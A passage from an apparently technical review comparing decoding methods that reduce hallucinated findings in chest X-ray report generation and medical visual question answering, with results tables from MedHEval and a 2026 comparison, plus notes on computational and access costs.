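The two models that already identified these findings well hardly improved. The simplest explanation is that the classifier supplies diagnoses that the weaker models miss. MAIRA-2 was probably weaker than usual here, because it was given only a single frontal film and its developers had trained it to also use earlier films and clinical text. Turning the classifier's labels directly into stock sentences would be a useful control for measuring how much the decoding adds to the classifier.

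An expert classifier that has learned shortcuts can pass them on to the report. Suppose the report generator gives pneumothorax a probability of 30% on a film with a drain and a healthy lung, and the classifier, having learned to rely on drains, gives it 90%. If the second stage worked on the finding as a whole, it would multiply the odds by 3 and raise the probability to 56%, enough to make the generator report a pneumothorax that isn't there. If the generator's own 30% also came from the drain, the method has counted the same cue twice. This risk is realistic, because the RoentMod experiments found that existing chest X-ray models raised their estimates for diseases that nobody had added to the film.

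The classifier's training data also matters. *CCD* names MIMIC-CXR as the training set in one place and CheXpert in another. If it was MIMIC-CXR, the classifier may have learned the patterns of the hospital that supplied the test films. RadGraph-F1 also rose on films from Indiana, from 16.52 to 21.12, so the benefit isn't confined to that hospital, though a cue such as a drain would also carry over to the Indiana films.

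### Testing the remedies on different kinds of error

In *MedHEval* (March 2025), Chang and colleagues tested seven general-purpose remedies. Four of them (VCD, M3ID, AVISC and DAMRO) contrast the model's normal output with its output from a degraded or altered visual input. DoLa contrasts the model's late layers with its early ones, PAI increases the attention paid to the image, and OPERA changes beam search to penalise over-reliance on a few earlier words. The table gives the results for LLaVA-Med-1.5. The knowledge score is another language model's rating of hallucination from 0 (none) to 5.

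| Remedy | Accuracy, visual questions on chest X-rays | Reported findings that were fabricated | Key findings recovered | Knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 19.74% | 13.27% | 1.76 |
| VCD | 67.2% | 21.06% | 13.95% | 1.79 |
| M3ID | 66.7% | 18.18% | 10.71% | 2.11 |
| AVISC | 66.5% | 19.16% | 11.82% | 1.82 |
| DAMRO | 65.4% | 18.28% | 14.88% | 1.76 |
| DoLa | 71.4% | 23.88% | 6.29% | 1.63 |
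| PAI | 73.1% | 24.12% | 7.82% | 1.61 |
| OPERA | 74.2% | 20.98% | 19.13% | 1.58 |

All four visual contrast methods lowered accuracy on the visual questions, which test for the errors these methods were designed to reduce. DoLa and PAI did well on those questions but made reports worse, with more fabrication and about half as many findings recovered. DAMRO had the lowest accuracy on the questions but slightly improved the reports. Accuracy on questions is therefore a poor basis for choosing a remedy for report generation.

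OPERA has the best overall record. On the older LLaVA-Med, it lowered the fabrication rate from 20.85% to 16.39% and raised the share of findings recovered from 25.17% to 27.55%. But it searches five candidate sequences at once, and the comparison doesn't include ordinary beam search, so some of the gain may come from beam search alone.

For questions that depend on the patient's history, every method lowered LLaVA-Med's accuracy, and only OPERA, PAI and DoLa raised LLaVA-Med-1.5's, though slightly. That makes sense for methods that give the image more weight relative to the text, since the facts needed to answer these questions are in the text.

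Kolli and colleagues' March 2026 comparison partly updates these results with newer models. It gives the change in overall accuracy relative to greedy decoding, in percentage points.

| Model and dataset | VCD | DoLa | OPERA | VGS-Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med, VQA-RAD | −5.93 | −6.30 | −4.59 | +4.11 |
| CheXagent, VQA-RAD | −1.46 | −1.69 | −1.57 | +0.86 |
| MedGemma, VQA-RAD | −1.87 | +7.06 | +1.95 | +8.16 |
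| LLaVA-Med, MIMIC-Diff-VQA | −2.06 | +0.29 | −5.25 | +4.47 |
| CheXagent, MIMIC-Diff-VQA | −4.37 | −2.77 | −5.04 | +0.12 |
| MedGemma, MIMIC-Diff-VQA | +0.45 | +5.39 | +2.24 | +9.12 |

VCD does little for medical models in either comparison. OPERA and DoLa helped LLaVA-Med with visual questions in *MedHEval* but mostly hurt it here, so neither is a safe default. VGS-Decoding comes first in every row, but Kolli and colleagues designed it, and on VQA-RAD its gain for CheXagent is about four questions out of 451. They also report in their ablation that computing the VGS without using it to reweight any words raised accuracy by 0.68 points, which is odd because greedy decoding should then give exactly the same answers. Their comparison doesn't separate visual, knowledge and context errors from one another, or fabrications from omissions, so it can't replace *MedHEval* on those points.

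### What each method needs

| Method | Access to the model | Extra computation | Extra model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedCFVQA | Training with separate branches | A second set of answer scores | None |
| VCD, VGS-Decoding | Probabilities of all candidate words | A second pass for every word | None |
| Clinical Contrastive Decoding | Probabilities of all candidate words | About 1.45 times the usual running time | A chest X-ray classifier |
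| OPERA | Internal attention values | Several candidate sequences | None |

Debiasing can take longer than the number of passes suggests. In a test on general-purpose models, *CRoPS* (2026) reports 215 seconds for ordinary sampling, 550 for VCD and 1,947 for OPERA. Chang and colleagues left OPERA out of their tests on LLaVA-NeXT because it needed too much memory.

Limited access to word probabilities is the bigger obstacle for a hospital that uses a commercial model over the internet. These services typically return only the text and at most the probabilities of the few most likely words, which isn't enough to correct a report word by word. For a single yes-or-no question, the hospital could send the prompt with and without the film and compare the odds, if the service returns probabilities for both answers. Even then, the hospital gets no usable estimate of the prior if the model responds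 to the text-only prompt by saying that no image was attached.
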